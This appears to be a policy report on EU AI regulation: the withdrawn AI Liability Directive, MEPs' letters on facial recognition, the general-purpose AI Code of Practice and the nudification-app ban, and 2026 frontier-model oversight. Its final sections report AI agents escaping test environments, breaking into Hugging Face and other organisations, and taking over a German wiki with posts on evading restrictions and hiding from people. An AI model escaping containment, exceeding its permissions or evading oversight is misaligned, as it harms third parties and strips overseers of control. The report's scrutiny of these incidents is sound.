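Under the proposal, a judge could have ordered the company behind a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the judge would have presumed that it had breached its duty. Once the claimant had shown a breach, the judge could also have presumed that the breach caused what the system did, if that was reasonably likely. In the recruitment case, the developer would then have had to show that bad training data did not cause the rejection. The applicant would still have had to prove that the rejection caused a loss. MEPs had asked for a law, and the Commission proposed one, as von der Leyen had promised, but the proposal left out the strict liability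 they had requested in 2020 and the compulsory insurance they had wanted since 2017.

### The withdrawal

The Parliament and the Council put the directive aside until they had finished the AI Act, whose definitions it borrowed. By then both institutions doubted that the directive was still suitable, according to Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*. In September 2024, a study by the Parliament's research service recommended a wider law with some strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The study also suggested turning the directive into a regulation on all software, according to the Parliament's page *AI liability directive*.

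Voss, now the rapporteur, set a long timetable, with a draft report planned for June 2025 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. Other MEPs disagreed about whether they needed the directive. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss defended it as a way to bring together 27 national liability laws but said MEPs would consider dropping it if it added no value. Meanwhile, the file was "languishing in the Council", according to MLex's *Timeline of EU’s AI Liability Directive takes shape*.

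In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The Commission presented the withdrawal as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Some critics suspected American pressure, because US Vice-President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris on the day the programme came out.

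Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave MEPs a fuller explanation in October 2026. According to Soares, he said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council" and had not expected an agreement soon. The Council's inaction supports this account, but the account leaves out the Parliament's own delay. MEPs had not adopted a position in more than two years, and their vote was still a year away. An early vote by a large majority could not have forced the governments to agree, but it would have made the proposal harder for the Commission to withdraw.

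That delay may also have weakened the case for going to court. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that the committee voted against challenging the withdrawal on 3 December 2025. The Parliament had sued three weeks earlier over the withdrawn proposal on patents for technical standards, but MEPs had adopted a position on that proposal in 2024, so they could argue that the Commission had overridden their completed work.

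Voss and Benifei had already asked the Commission to include an updated version in its next digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The Digital Omnibus of November 2025 did not contain one.

### Whether existing law is enough

Interest in the directive revived in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. In written question E-003743/2026 and in a debate in the full Parliament on 22 October, MEPs asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She compared AI companies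 to makers of phone chargers, who have to pay if a charger explodes in someone's house.

Opponents of a new law point to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said in the debate that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that more regulation would hold back European developers. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the act, had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin the week before that the act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

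The revised Product Liability Directive is the stronger part of this argument. The EU has made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault since 1985. The new version, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This is more generous to people injured by a defective AI product than the AI Liability Directive would have been, because they do not need to show that anyone was careless. It also meets part of what MEPs requested in 2017, though the Commission had started to evaluate the old rules before that vote. Member states have to apply the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *The EU's approach to AI liability*, so nobody yet knows how well it works, which is a reasonable argument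 for waiting.

But the new directive only lets individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. A rejected job applicant could not use it to claim for discrimination, and a company could not use it to claim if an AI agent broke into its systems. Claimants can claim only against the producer and others who supply the product, not against a bank or hospital that uses a sound AI system carelessly. A producer can also normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This may be a good defence when a model's makers do not fully understand how it works.

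The AI Act does not fill these gaps. Benifei points out that its fines punish companies but do not compensate victims. In 2026 the EU also postponed a core part of the act, in a package that Kokalari negotiated as one of the Parliament's two negotiators. Victims whom the product rules do not cover therefore have to rely on national law, which differs across 27 countries. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that these differences also deprive businesses of legal certainty. CEPA's *Europe struggles to address AI liability* adds that small firms and citizens who use AI bear risks that its developers create.

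Reviving the old text would be an odd way to answer these objections, however. As a directive on fault, it would have left most of the differences between national laws in place. A July 2025 study for the Parliament found that neither the directive nor the new product rules dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and recommended strict liability, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Voss and his colleagues had requested something close to this five years earlier.

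The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would also have been of limited use to a company that an escaped agent had hacked. The Product Liability Directive does not cover a model that its developer is still testing and has not put on the market. The withdrawn directive could have applied, because it did not require a product on sale and companies could have sued under it. But it would have let courts order disclosure only for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a general-purpose model under test is not normally one of these. The victim would have had to show that the developer was careless, without any new right to see the developer's records. A law for such cases would need to cover development and testing, as van Sparrentak proposed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so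 not all of the industry opposes the idea. But the MEPs who want new rules would need votes from Kokalari's group, and the governments that let the last proposal stall would also have to agree.

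## Three letters from MEPs about AI rules, 2021 to 2026

MEPs can write to the Commission without the majority of all members that a formal request for a law requires. In March 2021, 116 MEPs wrote in support of a campaign against facial recognition in public places and other harmful uses of AI. In March 2025, a few MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to object to a draft Code of Practice for the makers of general-purpose models. In January 2026, 57 MEPs called for a ban on apps that digitally undress people in photographs. The ban became law within seven months, but only because MEPs wrote it into a bill themselves after the Commission told them that existing law was enough.

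### Facial recognition, 2021

Facial recognition software measures a face on camera and looks for a match in a database, such as a police watch list. It can do this live, as people walk past, or later with recorded footage.

The 116 MEPs wrote to Ursula von der Leyen on 8 March 2021, six weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* (2021). They wanted the option to "ban or prohibit applications of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights", according to EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021). They were backing 62 civil society organisations, whose list of uses to ban started with mass surveillance of public spaces using people's faces or other physical features. Brando Benifei, one of the letter's organisers, later steered the AI Act through the Parliament.

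Von der Leyen replied three weeks later that all high-risk AI would face mandatory rules, and that uses incompatible with fundamental rights would face even stronger measures, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021). The Commission had already decided to ban some uses of AI more than a month before the MEPs asked it to. On 13 April the press reported on a leaked draft of the law, dating from January, that listed banned practices.

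The leaked text, which a French law blog posted as *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), was weak on surveillance. It banned indiscriminate surveillance only when applied to "all natural persons without differentiation", and it exempted public authorities protecting public security. Anyone could use facial recognition in public places with a permit from a data protection authority. Some limits were still in square brackets, including a maximum of six hours a day and 30 percent of a local area. Earlier drafts had suggested banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021), but the Commission had dropped the idea.

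MEPs wrote twice more that week. The two letters had 61 signatories between them, according to *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021), by the campaign Reclaim Your Face. The 40 MEPs who wrote on 15 April argued that the ban on indiscriminate surveillance would never apply, because no system could watch all eight billion people in the world. They added that public security was the usual justification for mass surveillance. They also feared that the permits would legalise surveillance that the GDPR already prohibited.

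The Commission published its proposal six days later. AI-Regulation's *Facial Recognition* (2021) collects the relevant provisions, so readers can compare the two texts.

| Subject | Leaked draft, January 2021 | Proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Allowed with a permit from a data protection authority | Banned, except to look for victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in 32 kinds of crime |
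| Approval for police use | The data protection authority, after a public notice of at least 15 working days | A judge or independent authority, afterwards if urgent; only where national law allows such use |
| Live use by companies and others | The same permit | No permit; data protection law applies |
| Recorded footage | The same permit | No permit; the system must pass an outside check before sale |
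| Indiscriminate surveillance | Banned, with an exemption for public security | No separate ban |

The proposal was stricter than the draft on live use by the police, which had alarmed campaigners most, but looser on almost everything else. Shops and football clubs would no longer have needed a permit or had to announce their plans. The police could search recorded footage without any of the new limits, although footage from an hour earlier can be used to identify demonstrators about as well as a live camera.

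The 116 MEPs may have influenced the ban on live police use, because they wrote between January and April, the period in which the Commission added it. But more than 50 organisations made a similar demand on 1 April, and nearly 50,000 people had signed a petition for a ban. Respondents to the Commission's public consultation were divided on a ban but overwhelmingly wanted new rules, according to *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the report of a workshop held that month. The same report lists France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark among the governments that defended police use under strict conditions. The proposal is closer to what those governments wanted than to what MEPs wanted. The letters of 15 and 16 April almost certainly came too late to influence it.

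On 10 May the president answered Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate MEP who had signed the letter of 15 April. Von der Leyen (2021) conceded only that the leaked document did not reflect the Commission's final position. She defended the exceptions, arguing that the technology could help to find missing children or respond to a specific terrorist threat.

### The Code of Practice, 2025

The AI Act only outlines the duties of companies that make general-purpose models and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice. The Commission had 13 independent experts write the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake,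 a former Dutch MEP. Signing the code is voluntary, but *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, calls it the default way to demonstrate compliance with the act, so signatories may feel free to neglect a duty that is missing from the code.

The experts published a third draft in March 2025. Companies with the most capable models would have to assess four risks: that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it could help with cyberattacks, that it could manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans could lose control of it. The draft listed risks to fundamental rights and democracy separately, as risks "for potential consideration" that companies could choose whether to assess.

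The experts made this split because they counted a risk as systemic only if it came from the abilities that set the most advanced models apart. A bias against women in a model's answers would not qualify, because older and weaker models have the same fault. CDT, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this would remove most risks to fundamental rights from scrutiny. In a joint letter with other organisations, CDT (2025) added that outside assessors would then examine only the risks that a company had chosen.

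In late March the negotiators of the AI Act wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* put the number of MEPs who signed at seven, but two had already left the Parliament. The five sitting members included Benifei and Axel Voss. Carme Artigas, who had represented the governments in the final talks of 2023, also signed, so the signatories came from both sides of that deal. They wrote that a voluntary assessment was "never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

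#### Can a code change a law?

The signatories based their legal case on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, alongside public health, safety and security. The act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide which companies have the heavier duties. They argued that once a model qualifies, its maker must assess every kind of systemic risk, much as the largest online platforms must under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law. They thought the experts had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the test for which risks the companies must examine.

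Finally, they cited rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice held that only the legislature may set the essential rules on a subject. The Parliament had won such a case in 2012, when the Court annulled rules on sea border patrols that the Council had adopted without the Parliament. If the Parliament and the Council had decided that companies must assess risks to fundamental rights, a code could not make that optional. The signatories asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did.

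The weak point in the MEPs' argument is the definition, which begins by describing systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The signatories left out those words when they quoted it. The experts could reasonably say they were applying the act as written. The 2012 ruling is also an imperfect precedent, because it concerned binding rules, while the code is voluntary and leaves the act's duties in place. But the MEPs had a good practical point, since a company that followed a code with a gap in it could claim to have done everything the law required.

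#### What changed by July

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025) kept the same four compulsory risks but dropped the separate list of optional ones. A company must now consider five types of risk, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and identify any that are systemic in its own model. The chapter's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes. The company must analyse and deal with any systemic risk it finds as it would one of the four.

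This met part of the MEPs' objection. Companies have to consider risks to fundamental rights, but they still judge for themselves whether such a risk is systemic, and the test still requires a link to the model's most advanced capabilities. A company can conclude that bias or disinformation does not qualify and assess it no further. WITNESS, a human rights group that had criticised the third draft, subtitled its assessment, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), "Progress Made, But the Real Test Lies Ahead".

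It is hard to say how much the MEPs' letter added, because the experts were still collecting comments on the draft and civil society groups were making the same complaint. It probably carried more weight than most comments, because it came from the people who had written the law and raised the prospect of a legal challenge. Meanwhile, American technology companies were campaigning against European regulation, and President Trump had called for tariffs in February over what the White House termed "overseas extortion", according to DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*. The Parliament had no vote on the code, which the Commission and the member states' representatives accepted on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply.

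### The ban on nudification apps, 2026

The final code includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among its examples of risks. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed the safety chapter. But the Commission could not enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and by then Grok had caused a scandal over such images.

Around New Year 2026, users of X, the social network owned by xAI, began asking the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January, often of women or minors, according to CNN figures reported by European Newsroom, a network of news agencies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters: "This is not spicy. This is illegal. This is appalling."

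MEPs sent several letters that month. On 8 January the liberal Renew group asked von der Leyen to use the Digital Services Act against X, according to MLex's *Grok prompts EU lawmakers to call for Commission action* (2026). On 15 January, 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left asked the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). They also asked whether the act's list of prohibited practices already covered such apps, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*. On 19 January, 54 MEPs wrote to von der Leyen about the dangers of X and called for a European alternative.

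#### The Commission's answer

Later in January the Commission took the route that Renew had suggested and opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover without a new law or a vote in the Parliament or the Council. It had been investigating X on other grounds since 2023, so it might well have opened this case without any letter.

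The Commission was much less willing to change the AI Act. When four centre-right MEPs sent a written question, Virkkunen replied that existing laws, above all the Digital Services Act, were enough, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) reported in March that the Commission, answering another question, had confirmed that the AI Act did not ban even apps that generate child sexual abuse images.

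These answers are consistent, since the images were illegal but the tools were not. Still, they left a gap. The Digital Services Act applies to services that host or spread content, such as X, so it may not cover a small company that sells an undressing app and lets customers save the pictures on their own phones. The AI Act regulated AI systems, but it only required makers and users of fake images to label them, which does little for the person in the picture. Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak MEP, wanted to "actually ban these systems that make this possible", according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*.

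The act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, and MLex noted that the Commission had missed the first deadline, in August 2025. However, a review could only have recommended a change, because adding a prohibition requires an amendment to the act.

#### A bill that was already open

MEPs were already considering a bill to amend the AI Act. The Commission had proposed this bill, the AI omnibus, in November 2025 alongside its proposals on the GDPR, to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. It had written the bill before the Grok scandal and had not included a ban on nudification apps.

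The lead MEPs, Arba Kokalari and the Irish Liberal Michael McNamara, left a ban on AI nudification apps out of their first draft, and MEPs disagreed over whether existing law was enough, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. By 18 March the committees had added one, and they approved the amended text by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament backed the ban later that month.

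The Council agreed to it in a deal on 7 May, about six weeks later. In June MEPs approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The result is a poor measure of opinion on the ban, because MEPs were voting on the whole bill, including the postponement. The law came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

#### What the ban covers

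The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the June vote, lists as forbidden output both child sexual abuse material and images, video or audio that show, without consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. The final version is broader than the committees' text of March, which mentioned only images of identifiable adults and children made without consent.

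Companies may not sell AI systems that generate such material in the EU unless they have "adequate technical safeguards" to prevent it. The condition is necessary because almost any good image generator could produce a naked body if its maker did nothing to stop it. An app advertised for undressing people is therefore illegal, while a general image generator is legal if its safeguards are adequate. Regulators and courts will decide what counts as adequate. Grok's makers said during the scandal that they had blocked deepfakes of real people, and the ban makes the quality of such measures a legal question.

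The law also forbids companies and public bodies to use AI systems for this purpose. It does not cover a teenager at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo, because the AI Act places no duties on private users. National criminal law must deal with such cases. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is slightly more than X could face under the Digital Services Act.

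### Who controlled the text

The number of signatures does not explain the letters' results. The Commission promised the 116 MEPs of 2021, about a sixth of the Parliament, what it had already planned. Five sitting MEPs got a partial change to the code in 2025. The 57 who wanted the nudification ban were about one in thirteen MEPs.

Who could change the text mattered more. In early 2021 the Commission was drafting the AI Act alone and could take as much or as little from the letters as it liked. In 2025 the Commission needed the experts to finish the code and the member states' representatives to accept it, but it did not need the Parliament. The signatories could only threaten a lawsuit with uncertain prospects and remind Virkkunen that she would meet some of them again in the next negotiation. In 2026 MEPs could amend the omnibus themselves, so they did not have to persuade the Commission.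 The deadline also gave them leverage, because the Commission and many governments wanted the bill in force before 2 August, when companies would otherwise have had to meet high-risk rules for which the technical standards were not ready.

The power to amend the text was not enough, though. MEPs could amend the original AI Act too, but they had to give up their ban on live facial recognition in the 2023 talks because governments wanted the police to have that technology. The nudification ban was the easiest of the three demands to grant, since no government wanted to defend apps that make fake nude images of women and children, and few companies would do so in public. MEPs might have won it even with less power over the text.

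Public outrage over Grok explains much of that. It brought together MEPs who seldom sign the same letter, and it probably led the lead negotiators to accept a ban that they had first left out. Outside the EU, Britain sped up a law against creating such images, and regulators in Brazil, Canada, Hong Kong and the United States raised concerns or opened investigations. But the Commission had faced the same outrage, and in March it still answered that existing laws were enough. Outrage made the ban popular, and the omnibus gave MEPs a bill they could amend to enact it without waiting for the Commission. If the scandal had broken a year earlier, they would have had no such bill. They could have formally requested a law, but their request on AI liability had shown how long that could take.

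But the bill that introduced the ban also postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2027. Those systems include biometric ones, so their outside checks do not yet apply. The Commission had offered these checks in 2021 instead of the wider ban on facial recognition that MEPs wanted.

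## Frontier AI models and escaped agents in 2026

The AI omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission still gained the power to enforce the Act against makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the preceding months, the EU faced two problems without that power. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and no EU body could use it. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. MEPs held hearings and debates on both problems. The Commission took several of the steps they wanted, though it usually had other reasons to do so.

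### Mythos and the wait for access

Because someone who finds a software flaw can exploit it as well as fix it, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos when it released the model in April. These organisations joined Project Glasswing, a programme that lets them search their systems for flaws before the model becomes more widely available. No EU agency was among the participants. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that an Anthropic employee later told MEPs that participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month.

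On 6 May the Parliament's internal market committee debated the cybersecurity risks of such models. Anthropic declined an invitation to attend, reportedly because it came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). MEPs from several groups thought EU law inadequate and asked the Commission to act urgently, but they favoured different remedies (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Socialist, wanted the EU to apply the Cyber Resilience Act sooner, although the Parliament had agreed to the later start date. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch Liberal, thought most of the risk came from outdated software and asked for guidelines to help companies get rid of it. Leïla Chaibi, of the French left, expected open-source models with similar abilities, possibly from China, within six to twelve months,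 and access to Mythos would do little about those models.

Despina Spanou, deputy head of the Commission's digital department, told the committee that the EU's cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof" and now needed to be applied properly. Lucilla Sioli, the director of its AI Office, was more worried. She said that Mythos had significant capabilities that other models would soon have too. But until August her office could only ask for access, and its talks with Anthropic had not produced any. From August it could demand information and access, impose fines and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

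By 11 May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, led the talks for the company. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, contrasted this offer with four or five meetings with Anthropic that had not yet covered access. He also said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the Commission's powers took effect.

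The full Parliament debated the matter on 19 May. Speakers from the centre-right, Socialist, Liberal and left-wing groups called for a dedicated European strategy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Many preferred funding European models, such as those of the French company Mistral, to placing new duties on model makers. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Green group, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replied that existing law "already provides us with the legal framework and operational tools", but she promised a list of actions on AI and cybersecurity in the coming weeks.

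By mid-July the Commission had launched an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to Sioli, it included a blueprint for organising access to the models and choosing trusted users. MEPs could therefore point to a strategy within eight weeks of asking for one. But Virkkunen had promised the list in the same debate, so her staff had probably already started on it, and MEPs got her to commit to it in public.

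#### How ENISA got access

Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. The Parliament's Liberal group condemned the order, and Christophe Grudler, a French member, said it proved the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies, according to Aziz-Rohlje's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). Washington lifted the restriction within weeks, after Anthropic worked to address its concerns.

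ENISA had access to the newer Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That was about five months after the first release.

Rivalry with OpenAI and the approach of August, when the Commission could start demanding access, seem likelier causes of Anthropic's offer than the Parliament's debates, although the offer came 11 days after the plenary debate. MEPs did embarrass Anthropic by drawing attention to its absence on 6 May, but the AI Office had been talking to the company before the committee met. OpenAI's offer had also made Anthropic look uncooperative, and refusing would have gained it little with the Commission's new power two months away. Anthropic might have invited ENISA without any pressure, because it was expanding Glasswing to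 about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Access for ENISA also falls short of what the AI Act allows. Glasswing gives the agency a tool for finding flaws, while the act lets the AI Office examine a model to check whether its maker is controlling the risks. An agency that depends on a company's invitation is poorly placed to carry out such an examination.

Anthropic appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but MEPs had no power to compel her to attend, and Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green, told Politico that the hearing had made it clear that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". Much of the hearing concerned the American restrictions, which had shifted the debate from the models' dangers to dependence on them. Greenberg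 said that the company welcomed its conversations with the AI Office and ENISA. He expected competitors to have models with similar abilities within months.

### Agents that left their tests

Before releasing a model, companies test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, in a closed environment meant to keep it away from real systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left such an environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which lasted five days, according to Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*. In another incident reported that month, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. At the end of July Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

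Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a report on Euronext. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, an official said the Commission was in contact with the companies and would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that senior officials said the same day that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The Commission named loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks the rules cover, according to Fortune (2026).

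A third OpenAI incident made the companies' openness look less reliable. In May or June, agents that had permission only to read DseWiki, a German programming site, took it over and wrote more than 18,000 posts, some of which discussed how to get round restrictions and hide from people. Benton reported that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet until outside researchers discovered it. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal report but would not say when. Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

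MEPs reacted by demanding enforcement of existing law. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chair the Parliament's working group on AI, both thought the AI Act covered the problem. Benifei wanted the AI Office to obtain access to models, evaluate them itself and require companies to reduce the risks "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". McNamara stressed that the office needed more staff.

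### The Commission's questions

The Commission responded mainly by sending the companies questions, which they are legally required to answer. It seems to have done so twice, so the two dates reported are probably both right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that dated the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) add detail on the sequence.

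| Date in 2026 | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 24 August | First formal requests, to some makers of the most advanced models and to more than 30 companies on copyright | Protection of models against theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of how people use the models; compliance with copyright rules |
| 9 October | Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, and mentions several Chinese companies | Security, including whether companies keep models in environments they cannot leave |
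| October to November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes the companies have made since, and reports that new models are harder to monitor |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open in December or January | The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies |

It is less certain that OpenAI and Anthropic received the August questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv at the time that she had not written to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them, possibly including these two. Euronews reported that the AI Office sent the two companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). However, in October Virkkunen listed the subjects of the first requests,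 and they closely match those of August. Most likely, both companies received the general questions in late August and the questions about their incidents in the autumn.

The start of enforcement best explains the August round. The Commission sent the requests little more than three weeks after it gained its powers, and many of its questions had nothing to do with escaped agents. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. The July disclosures probably made the security questions more urgent. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) suggested this by linking the requests to hacking incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But the Commission would very likely have asked about security anyway, because the AI Act requires the companies to protect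 their most capable models.

The incidents and the companies' inadequate answers explain the Commission's later questions better than anything MEPs did. Benifei had called for the move from voluntary documents to compulsory requests, but the AI Office could see for itself that the documents were inadequate, and some of the agents' activity had affected a European site. In an open letter to the national leaders, reported by Uuk in November, two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined campaigners and researchers in asking the EU to follow up the requests with every step the act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. By then the Commission was already questioning both companies about the incidents, so the letter can at most have encouraged it to continue.

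The Commission also told the public little. In early September Regnier would not give details of its discussions with the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and Virkkunen did not name OpenAI and Anthropic until October. For six weeks MEPs could not tell from the Commission's public statements whether it had formally questioned the two companies that concerned them most.

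### Whether the AI Act covers a failed test

No court has decided whether the AI Act covers incidents that happen during testing, a question that a formal investigation would raise. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because they happened during testing.

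The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. That phrase would have little purpose if the duties covered only what happens after release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before it goes on sale.

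The legal text supports the companies more clearly if the escaped agents ran on models that were not yet on the market. The Commission has a stronger case if a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, because the exemption ends when a model goes on the market. The Commission can also partly avoid the issue by examining how a company protects and monitors the models it sells, since an agent's escape from a test shows that the company's controls can fail, whichever model the agent ran on.

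The act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. It defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. Although the agents reached real systems, an escape that the company was trying to prevent is hard to fit into that definition.

The timing is a further difficulty, because the agents broke into Hugging Face and the three organisations before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission could avoid an argument about whether it can punish earlier conduct by investigating the companies' present safeguards. If it found a breach, it could fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

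There is a reasonable policy case for the exemption, because laboratories need to find out what a dangerous model can do before they release it, and a company that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong may test less or disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their July incidents themselves. But the exemption makes most sense when a test can harm only the company running it. Hugging Face and the three organisations had not agreed to take part, and the harm to them did not depend on whether the model was on sale.

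### What MEPs can do under the AI Act

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request information and, if a company does not reply, repeat the request and fine the company. It can also evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. MEPs cannot order any of these steps or appeal if the Commission declines to take them. The act also gives MEPs no formal right to alert the AI Office or lodge a complaint. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

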